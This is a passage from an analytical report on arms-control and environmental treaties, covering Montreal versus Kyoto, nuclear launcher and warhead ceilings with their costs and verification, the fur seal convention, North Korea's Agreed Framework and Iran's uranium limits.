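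### The contrast with the Kyoto Protocol

Ten years after Montreal, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases. It called for industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, with a 7 per cent cut for the United States. It set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein argues that the United States supported Montreal and rejected Kyoto after weighing the benefits and costs of each to itself.

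| Effect on the United States, $ billion | Montreal (1985 prices) | Kyoto (1990 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |

The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion without effective trading. The benefits were low because Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest, and most forecasters expected climate change to harm the United States less than other countries.

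In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

Many of the countries that did join had promised little. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, but its economy had shrunk so much that its emissions were already 30 per cent lower by 1997. It could also expect to earn money by selling its unused permits. Britain had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent and had already cut them by 5. For these countries V was small or even negative, while the United States would have had to reverse a rising trend in its emissions.

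Sunstein warns that comparing the Montreal and Kyoto protocols provides "only two data points". The treaties differed in almost everything that might explain why the American position on them differed. In 1997 the world had no cheap replacement for fossil fuels, which matter much more to an economy than spray cans and refrigerants. Unlike Montreal, Kyoto also had no trade restrictions on non-members and no limits for developing countries. The comparison fits the view that perceived costs and benefits decided the American position, but it can't show how much each of the other differences mattered.

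The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable either. The EPA gave relatively heavy weight to people in the distant future, and Sunstein notes that doing the same for climate change would greatly raise the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Even so, Kyoto's benefits to the United States would have needed to be 27 times higher to match the expected costs. Most senators probably did not study such figures, and Sunstein argues only that they had a rough sense of them.

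In a response published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objects that the comparison downplays important differences between the two problems. He also considers cost-benefit analysis unreliable. The first objection weakens any general lesson from the pair, but it does not undermine the evidence that a cost-benefit analysis helped settle the dispute inside the Reagan administration.

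### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

If the United States stood to gain from acting alone, the treaty may have caused less of the early reduction in emissions than it seems. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this idea in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using data on emission cuts in the late 1980s. The ozone layer is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays to protect it. Without cooperation, each country would cut its emissions only as far as its own interest justified, given what the others were doing. Richer countries would be expected to cut more because they could afford to spend more on protection.

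The data fitted this prediction. The economists found that cuts rose almost in proportion to national income, after allowing for differences in how much countries valued the ozone layer. In a related paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch report that income and two measures of these preferences explain most of the variation in cuts between countries. They conclude that the early cuts were consistent with countries acting on their own.

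Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, challenges the emissions data. Many of the figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the records, and these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. Wagner argues that the method used to fill the gaps helped produce the close link between cuts and income.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, reply that they used the data available at the time, which governments had to act on. This defence is reasonable for studying what governments believed about one another, but weaker for measuring how much each country actually cut.

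Richer countries generally used more CFCs, so a treaty that required the same percentage cut from every country could also produce a similar link with income. Some governments may have cut their use early because they expected limits soon, in which case the negotiations caused part of the reduction before the treaty took effect.

In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and, contrary to Murdoch and Sandler, found that the treaty had a real effect. Both findings could be partly right, because self-interest explains the first cuts in rich countries much more easily than the later phase-out in poor ones. That later phase-out mattered because, according to the American forecast, cuts by the United States alone would have prevented almost none of the ozone loss by 2100.

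### Does a faster phase-down cost less?

The original bargain gave developing countries extra time to comply, which was meant to benefit them. Andersen and colleagues argue that for HFCs this grace period has become a burden. People continue to buy air conditioners that use outdated refrigerants, and those machines need servicing for years. Buyers also pay for more electricity than they would with better equipment.

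Their main example is the Chinese market for room air conditioners, where a refrigerant called R-32 has largely replaced an older blend, R-410A, well ahead of the Kigali schedule. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to switch early because R-32 is cheaper to make than the newer patented blends and more efficient than R-410A in hot weather. Propane is another option, but it is highly flammable and suits only equipment that needs little refrigerant.

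A new air conditioner may cost slightly more to buy, but Andersen and colleagues expect savings on electricity and servicing to make up for this. If an efficient model cost $30 more and saved $15 a year, for example, its owner would recover the extra cost in two years. They also expect cleaner air where power stations burn less fuel, and lower costs for the Fund's donors. The main losers would be fluorocarbon manufacturers, whose customers would switch to other products or recycle more of the gas they already have.

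The case is strongest for equipment people have not yet bought. Scrapping a working machine early is more expensive, and a family short of cash may choose the cheaper model even if it costs more in the long run. Factories also have to pay for conversion before their customers save anything. The Panel's estimate of more than $1.2 billion for 2027 to 2029 suggests that developing countries still face large initial costs, even where the change would eventually pay for itself.

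## Did ceilings on nuclear weapons cost or save money?

Nuclear ceilings saved money only when they stopped a government from buying weapons it would otherwise have bought, and in 1972 the United States was planning few purchases that a ceiling would have stopped. Its first agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, and both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile. Later treaties also limited warheads and may have prevented a very expensive expansion. But American spending on nuclear forces grew quickly while the last of these treaties, New START, was still in force. New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

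### The freeze of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze their long-range missile forces for five years while they negotiated reductions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). The agreement counted launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine launch tubes.

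Under Article I in *1972 SALT I* (1972), neither country could start building new fixed silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Article II barred them from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. Article III limited submarine missile tubes to the number in service or under construction on the day of signing. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the resulting limits.

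| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet total was 38 per cent larger. It included unfinished silos, and Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the number in service at 91 below the limit. A country had to dismantle an older launcher for each submarine tube it added above the starting level, up to the maximum. The United States could reach 710 tubes only by giving up its 54 oldest silos, so its total would still have been 1,710.

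The freeze did not cover missiles on mobile launch vehicles. American negotiators wanted to ban these missiles because their numbers would be hard to verify. They settled for a formal statement that the United States would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2021).

### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The United States had added no long-range missiles since 1967. During the SALT I talks, the Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from about 1,000 to about 1,500, adding about 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. A freeze therefore stopped a Soviet buildup, while the United States had none under way to stop.

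Officials planned to defend the agreement on those grounds. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, advised comparing the deal with what would happen without it. The United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

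The United States gave up almost nothing, so V in the acceptance condition was close to zero. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gave up. At 200 missiles a year, it would have added about 1,000 in five more years, but according to the notes it may not have intended to build any more silos. If the American forecast was right, the limit on submarines seems to have been a bigger sacrifice.

The United States also had advantages that the agreement did not limit. It had about 450 long-range bombers to the Soviet Union's 190, and it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Kissinger told the National Security Council in 1973 that the United States had conceded "quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

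The agreement did not cover bombers because the two countries disagreed about which aircraft to count. The Soviet Union wanted to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach its territory, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe.

Critics replied that the American technological lead would not last. They argued that the Soviet Union could learn to put more warheads on its missiles, while the agreement stopped the United States from catching up in launchers. One witness before Congress called the agreements "basically promissory in nature", because supporters defended them mainly as a step towards better ones (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022).

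The administration itself would not accept unequal totals for long. Kissinger told the Council that the next agreement could not leave serious inequalities, if only because other countries would assume the United States was inferior. Japanese officers had objected to the 5:5:3 ratio for a similar reason. But SALT I lasted only five years, and its inequality favoured the country that was behind in technology.

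### The cap on missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two governments signed alongside the Interim Agreement, limited systems for shooting down incoming warheads and had no end date. *SALT Treaties* gives the limit as two sites for each country, with 100 launchers at each. One site could protect the capital and the other a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each.

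The American system, Safeguard, was already in political trouble. Kissinger's office thought Congress would not pay for the full version "under any circumstances" and supported even a four-site version mostly as a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union could have offset Safeguard by building more missiles, and a better defence for missile silos was still years away. According to the notes, critics would probably call what remained "a worthless ICBM defense" and a Washington site that nobody wanted.

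Safeguard was still useful in the negotiations. Kissinger said in 1973 that the United States got the SALT I agreement only because it had an active ABM programme. The money spent on Safeguard therefore helped secure some Soviet restraint, even though the system offered little protection.

The Soviet Union was willing to limit missile defences on their own before the United States was. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, it proposed an agreement in December 1970 on ABM systems alone, which would have left it free to keep modernising its offensive missiles. Its defensive technology was also weak. American intelligence judged in 1973 that a new Soviet system would do little against the latest American missiles, though it might stop less advanced ones such as China's.

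The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences also reduced the pressure to build missiles. Suppose a country wants 100 warheads to reach their targets and its rival can shoot down half of those fired. The country needs 200 warheads, or 400 if the rival improves its defence to stop three quarters. Both countries have then spent more, and the same number of warheads would get through.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That helps explain why officials who disagreed about nuclear strategy could all support the treaty. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

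### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send several warheads to different targets. American Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads, and the Poseidon missiles on submarines could carry ten. Kissinger's office expected MIRVs to raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100 without new silos.

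MIRVs, which let one missile carry warheads to several targets, were a substitute for launchers, as cruisers had been for battleships after 1922. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs in early 1973, so the missiles in its 1,618 permitted silos could hit at most 1,618 separate targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the totals for 1990.

| 1990 | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
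|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,000 | 2,450 | 1,398 | 6,612 |
| Submarine missiles | 672 | 5,760 | 940 | 2,804 |
| Bombers | 574 | 2,353 | 162 | 855 |
| Total | 2,246 | 10,563 | 2,500 | 10,271 |

Excluding bombers, both countries had slightly fewer missile launchers in 1990 than the 1972 totals. But by 1990 the average American missile carried about five warheads and the average Soviet one about four. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* estimates that the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

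The change also made a first strike more tempting. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos, so the side that fires first may destroy more missiles than it uses. Kissinger told the Council that the real threat came from the number of accurate warheads rather than the number of launchers.

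Accounts differ on who was to blame for leaving MIRVs out of the agreement. According to the briefing notes, which were a guide to defending the agreement, the United States proposed to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment but refused the inspections this would have required. But the United States was ahead and wanted to stay ahead. In private, Kissinger recalled that Nixon had rejected moves to limit the American programme when it was new, and called this "a very wise decision".

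By 1973 Kissinger thought the United States had about a year and a half to restrain Soviet MIRVs before testing began and made a limit impossible to verify. The United States missed that chance. SALT II limited MIRVs only moderately in 1979, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), and by 1990 the Soviet Union had more than twice as many warheads on land-based missiles as the United States.

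### What START I and New START counted

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. New START, signed in 2010, set much lower ceilings and changed the counting rules. Two agreements came between them, though START II never entered into force. The last column below shows how many warheads the same American force of 2020 had under each set of counting rules, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020).

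| Treaty | Ceiling on missiles and bombers | Ceiling on warheads | US warheads in 2020 by its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1,600 | 6,000 | 3,920 |
| START II | None | 3,000–3,500 | 2,760 |
| Moscow Treaty (2003) | None | 1,700–2,200 | 1,962 |
| New START | 800, of which 700 deployed | 1,550 | 1,467 |

START I counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had ever tested on that type. Each country could observe the other's tests, so it did not have to look inside every missile. The counting rules were more lenient for bombers. The first 150 aircraft with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although a B-52 could carry 20, and a bomber with only bombs counted as one.

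New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile and counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. A hypothetical force might have 20 missiles, each tested with eight warheads but loaded with four, and five bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles. START I would count eight warheads per missile and ten per bomber, for a total of 210, while New START would count four per missile and one per bomber, for a total of 85. With its bombers fully loaded, the force could deliver 180 warheads.

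The newer rule gave a more accurate count of the warheads on missiles but left both countries with empty warhead slots that they could fill later. It also required closer inspection. Each country could make up to 18 on-site visits a year and check how many warheads were on a missile of its choice.

### What did the ceilings save?

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 what it would cost the United States to expand its nuclear forces to the levels allowed by earlier treaties if New START ended. It considered a cheaper method, mainly adding warheads to existing missiles and bombers, and a more expensive one, buying new missiles, submarines and bombers.

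| Expand to the level of | Method | One-time cost, $ billion (2020 prices) | Extra yearly cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty | No change to plans | 0 | 0 |
| START II | Add warheads | 0.1 | 0 |
| START II | Buy missiles, submarines and bombers | 114–172 | 3–8 |
| START I | Add warheads and buy what is still needed | 88–149 | 4–10 |
| START I | Buy missiles, submarines and bombers | 410–439 | 24–28 |

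Producing the new missiles, submarines and bombers in the existing plan was already going to cost $240 billion, so the most expensive option would have nearly tripled that bill. All the estimates leave out research, new bases and the production of extra warheads, so a large expansion would cost more than estimated, perhaps much more.

SALT I saved so little money because it limited launchers but let countries add warheads to existing missiles. Filling empty places on those missiles, the cheap way to reach the START II level, costs less than a thousandth as much as buying new launchers for the same number of warheads. A warhead ceiling limits such additions, but it saves much money only if a country would have to buy new launchers to exceed it.

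Whether New START saved anything like $400 billion depends on what the United States would have done without it. The Budget Office notes that a country could keep its existing plans, in which case the saving would be zero. Soon after the treaty took effect, the Defense Department concluded that no plausible Russian expansion would bring a significant military advantage, mainly because American submarines at sea could survive an attack. This gave the United States a reason not to match such an expansion, but the Budget Office expected that Washington might still respond to a large Russian lead for political reasons, to reassure allies.

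The 1972 agreements probably saved little money too. The Interim Agreement cancelled no American missiles, and Congress was unlikely to pay for the full Safeguard system anyway. Soviet savings may have been larger because the Soviet Union was still building quickly, though it spent heavily on new missiles for its existing silos.

Ceilings on the number of weapons also do not limit the price of each one. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) projects spending of $946 billion over those ten years, or about $95 billion a year. That is 25 per cent more than the office's projection two years earlier, partly because the period starts later and partly because costs rose, especially for the Sentinel missile that will replace Minuteman. Nuclear forces' share of American defence funding rose from 3.9 per cent in 2014 to 7.4 per cent in the 2025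 plans, although New START was in force throughout.

The $946 billion includes $357 billion for operating and maintaining the forces and $309 billion for modernising the weapons and their delivery systems. Much of the rest is for laboratories, communications and early warning, and $129 billion is for likely cost overruns. A smaller force would save some of this, but a country that wants even a few hundred weapons still needs laboratories and warning systems.

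### The price of verification and votes

Verification added little cost. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats the budget for inspectors as negligible next to the cost of arming. Satellites are expensive, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have wanted them to watch each other even without a treaty.

Ending verification might cost more than continuing it. Without inspections and exchanges of data, the United States would have to rely more on satellites, and two recent missile-warning satellites cost an average of $1.1 billion each. Like earlier treaties, New START banned each country from interfering with the other's satellites, and that ban ended when the treaty did. The Budget Office did not estimate the total cost because it could not tell how the United States would respond.

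Winning political support for the treaties sometimes cost much more. In the 1972 briefing notes, the administration asked Congress to approve the agreements and to back new weapons, including the submarine that became Trident and the B-1 bomber. These programmes reassured senators that the United States was not falling behind, and the administration hoped they would give it leverage in the next talks. In 1973 the defence secretary, Elliot Richardson, put the cost of the B-1 at about $13 billion. The Obama administration similarly promised more money for the nuclear weapons complex in 2010 while it sought Senate votes for New START.

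The treaties were not responsible for the whole cost, because work on the B-1 and Trident had begun before the signing and ageing weapons eventually need replacement. Nixon also complained in 1973 that "euphoria about SALT One" was encouraging senators to cut defence spending, and he wanted officials to lobby them against it. The promised weapons pushed spending up and the hope of savings pushed it down, so SALT I could have raised or lowered the American budget overall.

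### Why both countries could live with a ceiling

The American and Soviet nuclear forces were roughly equal by 1972, though made up differently. Time reported that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw "relative strategic parity" between them. Each country had more of something than the other, so neither had to accept being clearly behind.

Both forces were also larger than deterrence seemed to require. If enough submarines could survive an attack and retaliate, an extra hundred silos would add little. Kissinger asked the Council what difference it made if silos were vulnerable when bombers and submarines were not. A serious answer was that the Soviet Union could then concentrate on the bombers and submarines. But the large surplus meant that a modest counting error or some cheating would not decide a war. The naval powers of 1922 had less room for error, because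 their planners thought a difference of ten percentage points could settle a battle.

Fear of nuclear war gave both governments a common interest that did not depend on saving money. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that the two governments wanted to protect their shared dominance of world politics, because challenges to it might draw them into a conflict. On this view, R was large even when A was small.

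### Why inspection can be dangerous

A government will not keep to a ceiling if it thinks the other side can cheat unseen. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspecting everything is often impossible because inspectors learn more than they need to know. For example, a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles can also show how to attack the base. They argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must be close enough to catch cheating without exposing the inspected country to attack.

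Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal holds if:

chance of discovery × joint gain from the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of arming

The left side is the most that the cheating state can expect to lose, since the other state can't reward compliance with more than the joint gain. The other state discovers the secret programme either when it succeeds and becomes obvious, or by detecting it earlier. In the invented figures below, a programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, success is worth 100 to the cheater, and an attempt costs 1.

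| | Spies only | Satellites | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Total chance of discovery | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| Joint gain from the deal | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 5.6 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| Expected gain minus cost | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Does the deal hold? | No | Yes | No |

Satellites make the deal possible by raising the chance that cheating will be discovered. Inspectors raise that chance further, but in this case they also learn so much that the inspecting state could win a war with small losses. Avoiding war is then worth less to that state, and the joint gain falls from 20 to 8, which is too little to reward the other state for keeping its promise.

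SALT I fits the model well. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. With satellites, neither country had to admit the other's inspectors. A silo is far easier to count from above than an AI chip because it is large, fixed and slow to build.

The Washington treaty worked in much the same way. The naval powers needed no inspections because spies and newspapers could report on a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, because reservists and civil aircraft factories could quickly switch to military use. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it.

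The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how governments can reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. It banned a class of smaller missiles carried on vehicles, so satellites alone were not enough to check compliance. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most secret factories. The final plan allowed close monitoring at only one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

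Iraq in the 1990s was a severe case. To check that it had abandoned its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed intelligence officers in earlier inspection teams. Saddam blocked the most intrusive visits, which Washington took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict Iraq could have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

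The argument is better at explaining which weapons governments could limit than which ones they wanted to limit. The briefing notes described tests and deployment of MIRVs as the easiest to verify, yet Nixon chose not to restrain the American programme while it was ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply to such cases that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. But a country with a growing lead may not believe that a rival would accept a deal that preserved that lead.

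### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but had said it would respect the ceilings. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks took place.

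Those six months ended without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the American side for the failure to extend New START and said it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is evidence of Moscow's position, not of American intentions. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms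 Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable. Vladimir Putin acknowledged that it had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

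Adding China makes it harder to repeat the old bargain between equals. Donald Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, China asked whether the United States would give up 2,000. He thought a country needed only about ten, but called deep cuts "a hard thing to do for me". However, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins talks.

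If the United States decides to expand its deployed arsenal, it can start by putting stored warheads on its existing missiles. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that extra missiles, submarines and bombers would probably not be ready before the late 2030s or early 2040s, so most of the spending would come decades after the ceiling ended.

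## When have states been paid to stop producing?

In 1911, Japan and Canada agreed to stop hunting seals at sea in exchange for a share of the skins that other countries took on land. The deal lasted almost thirty years. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in exchange for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. It received most of the oil but never the reactors, and the freeze ended after eight years. Under a 2015 deal, Iran cut its uranium stock and enrichment capacity in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States reimposed its sanctions less than three years after lifting them.

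### A share of the seal skins

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend much of the year at sea. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States bought with Alaska in 1867. Smaller herds bred on Russia's Commander Islands and on Robben Island, which Japan took from Russia in 1905. Canada had no herd and Japan had only a small one, so their crews hunted other countries' seals in open water.

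Hunting seals at sea was wasteful. Many sank after the crews shot them, and many were nursing females whose pups starved on shore. Hunters on land could choose young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with dozens of females. The Pribilof herd probably numbered two million or more in 1867, but only 100,000 to 300,000 by about 1910, depending on the estimate.

The United States could not stop the hunt alone. It seized Canadian ships in the 1880s, but in 1893 an international tribunal rejected its claim to control sealing across the Bering Sea. In 1897 the United States signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* with Japan and Russia. The agreement needed the consent of Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations. Britain disapproved, and the agreement never took effect.

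The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which four countries signed in July 1911, banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel. Each country with a herd promised the others part of its yearly harvest.

| Skins taken on | Canada's share | Japan's share | US share | Russia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 15% | 15% | 70% | None |
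| Russian islands | 15% | 15% | None | 70% |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

Few seals were left, so the first shares would be small. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, and recovered the money by keeping some of the skins later due to them. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, whereas a 15 per cent share of a 5,000-skin harvest, for example, would have been only 750.

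If the United States stopped the killing to let the herd recover, it owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could later take back in skins with 4 per cent interest. It owed nothing if the herd had fallen below 100,000. The payment rule soon mattered, because in 1912 Congress banned commercial killing on the islands for five years.

Russia and Japan could suspend their harvests only during the first five years. After that, they normally had to kill at least 5 per cent of their seals each year, so they could not withhold the other countries' shares by killing none.

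All four countries could gain because the ban made the herds more valuable. Suppose Canadian crews took 10,000 skins a year at sea, sold them for $30 each and spent $25 a skin on ships and wages. Their profit would be $50,000. A 15 per cent share of 20,000 skins taken on land would give Canada 3,000 skins worth $90,000, with almost no hunting costs. But the skins went to an agent of the Canadian government, so the sealers would gain only if the government passed some of the money on to them.

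The convention also made cheating difficult. The United States, Russia and Japan had to patrol the waters around their herds, and any party's navy could seize an offending ship outside another party's territorial waters. The parties closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of skins without an official mark, which mattered because London was a main market for furs. Only indigenous people using small canoes and no firearms could still legally hunt seals at sea.

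By 1940 the Pribilof herd had recovered to between 1.5 million and just over two million seals. The United States was then taking around 60,000 skins a year, which made Japan's share about 9,000. Japan nevertheless gave the required twelve months' notice in October 1940 and left the treaty a year later. It complained that the larger herd was eating fish that Japanese boats could catch, so the recovery had increased Japan's costs as well as its payment. Relations with the United States were also close to breaking down, so the fishing complaint may not have been decisive. After the war the same four countries agreed to the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which again banned commercial sealing at sea.

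### Oil and reactors for North Korea

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, whose used fuel contained plutonium, and was building two larger ones. A dispute over inspections became an 18-month crisis, which ended with a deal in October 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The *Agreed Framework* (1994) set out an exchange in stages and provided for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, to monitor the freeze.

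| Stage | North Korea | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze the reactors and related plants | |
| Within three months | Reduce trade barriers | Reduce trade barriers and start oil deliveries |
| Until the first new reactor is complete | Maintain the freeze | Build up to 500,000 tons of oil a year |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Comply fully with IAEA inspections | Complete a significant part of the reactor project |
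| When both reactors are complete (target 2003) | Finish dismantling the old reactors | Supply 2,000 megawatts of capacity |

The new reactors were less suited to making plutonium for bombs. The oil was meant to replace the energy North Korea lost by freezing its own reactors. The plan postponed the hardest steps for both sides. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), North Korea could wait at least five years before dismantling its reactors and accepting a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites.

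The delays began with the reactor contract, which the United States had promised to try to sign within six months. North Korea objected to a South Korean design, and the contract was not signed until December 1995. The project stalled again in 1996, when a North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea. In 1998, Japan briefly withheld its share of the funding after North Korea fired a long-range rocket over the country. North Korea then withdrew many of its workers from the site over a wage dispute.

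The American side was also late. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived behind schedule, and the United States did not lift most trade restrictions until 2000. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the roughly $4.6 billion cost of the reactors through an international consortium, KEDO. KEDO had to negotiate 14 protocols separate from the main contract. *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, an undated Congressional Research Service report, counted five of them as complete. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002, a few months before the target year for finishing both reactors.

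That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, which could replace plutonium in a bomb. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities. But the deal also committed North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment, so Washington regarded the programme as a breach. Washington said North Korean officials had admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied this.

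In November, KEDO's members decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted the small reactor in February. It also extracted plutonium from some 8,000 used fuel rods that had been in storage throughout the freeze. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and KEDO abandoned the power reactors that year.

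The freeze did have lasting effects. North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two larger reactors, which could have produced far more plutonium than the small one, decayed so badly that it never finished them. It is uncertain whether the United States would have done better to keep supplying oil while it argued about uranium, because it would have been paying for a partial freeze while North Korea worked on a substitute.

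### Iran's stock and centrifuge caps

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The plan limited how much enriched uranium Iran could hold and how quickly it could make more.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Many power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67 per cent and hold only 300 kilograms of the gas at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

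Uranium makes up about 68 per cent of the gas by weight, so 300 kilograms of gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, about 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb, so Iran would have needed more than three times the permitted stock, even if it had lost no uranium-235 in further enrichment.

*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, allowed Iran to run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. Iran could keep another 1,044 at Fordow, an underground site, but could not use them to enrich uranium. It removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American officials estimated that the limits together lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material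 for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

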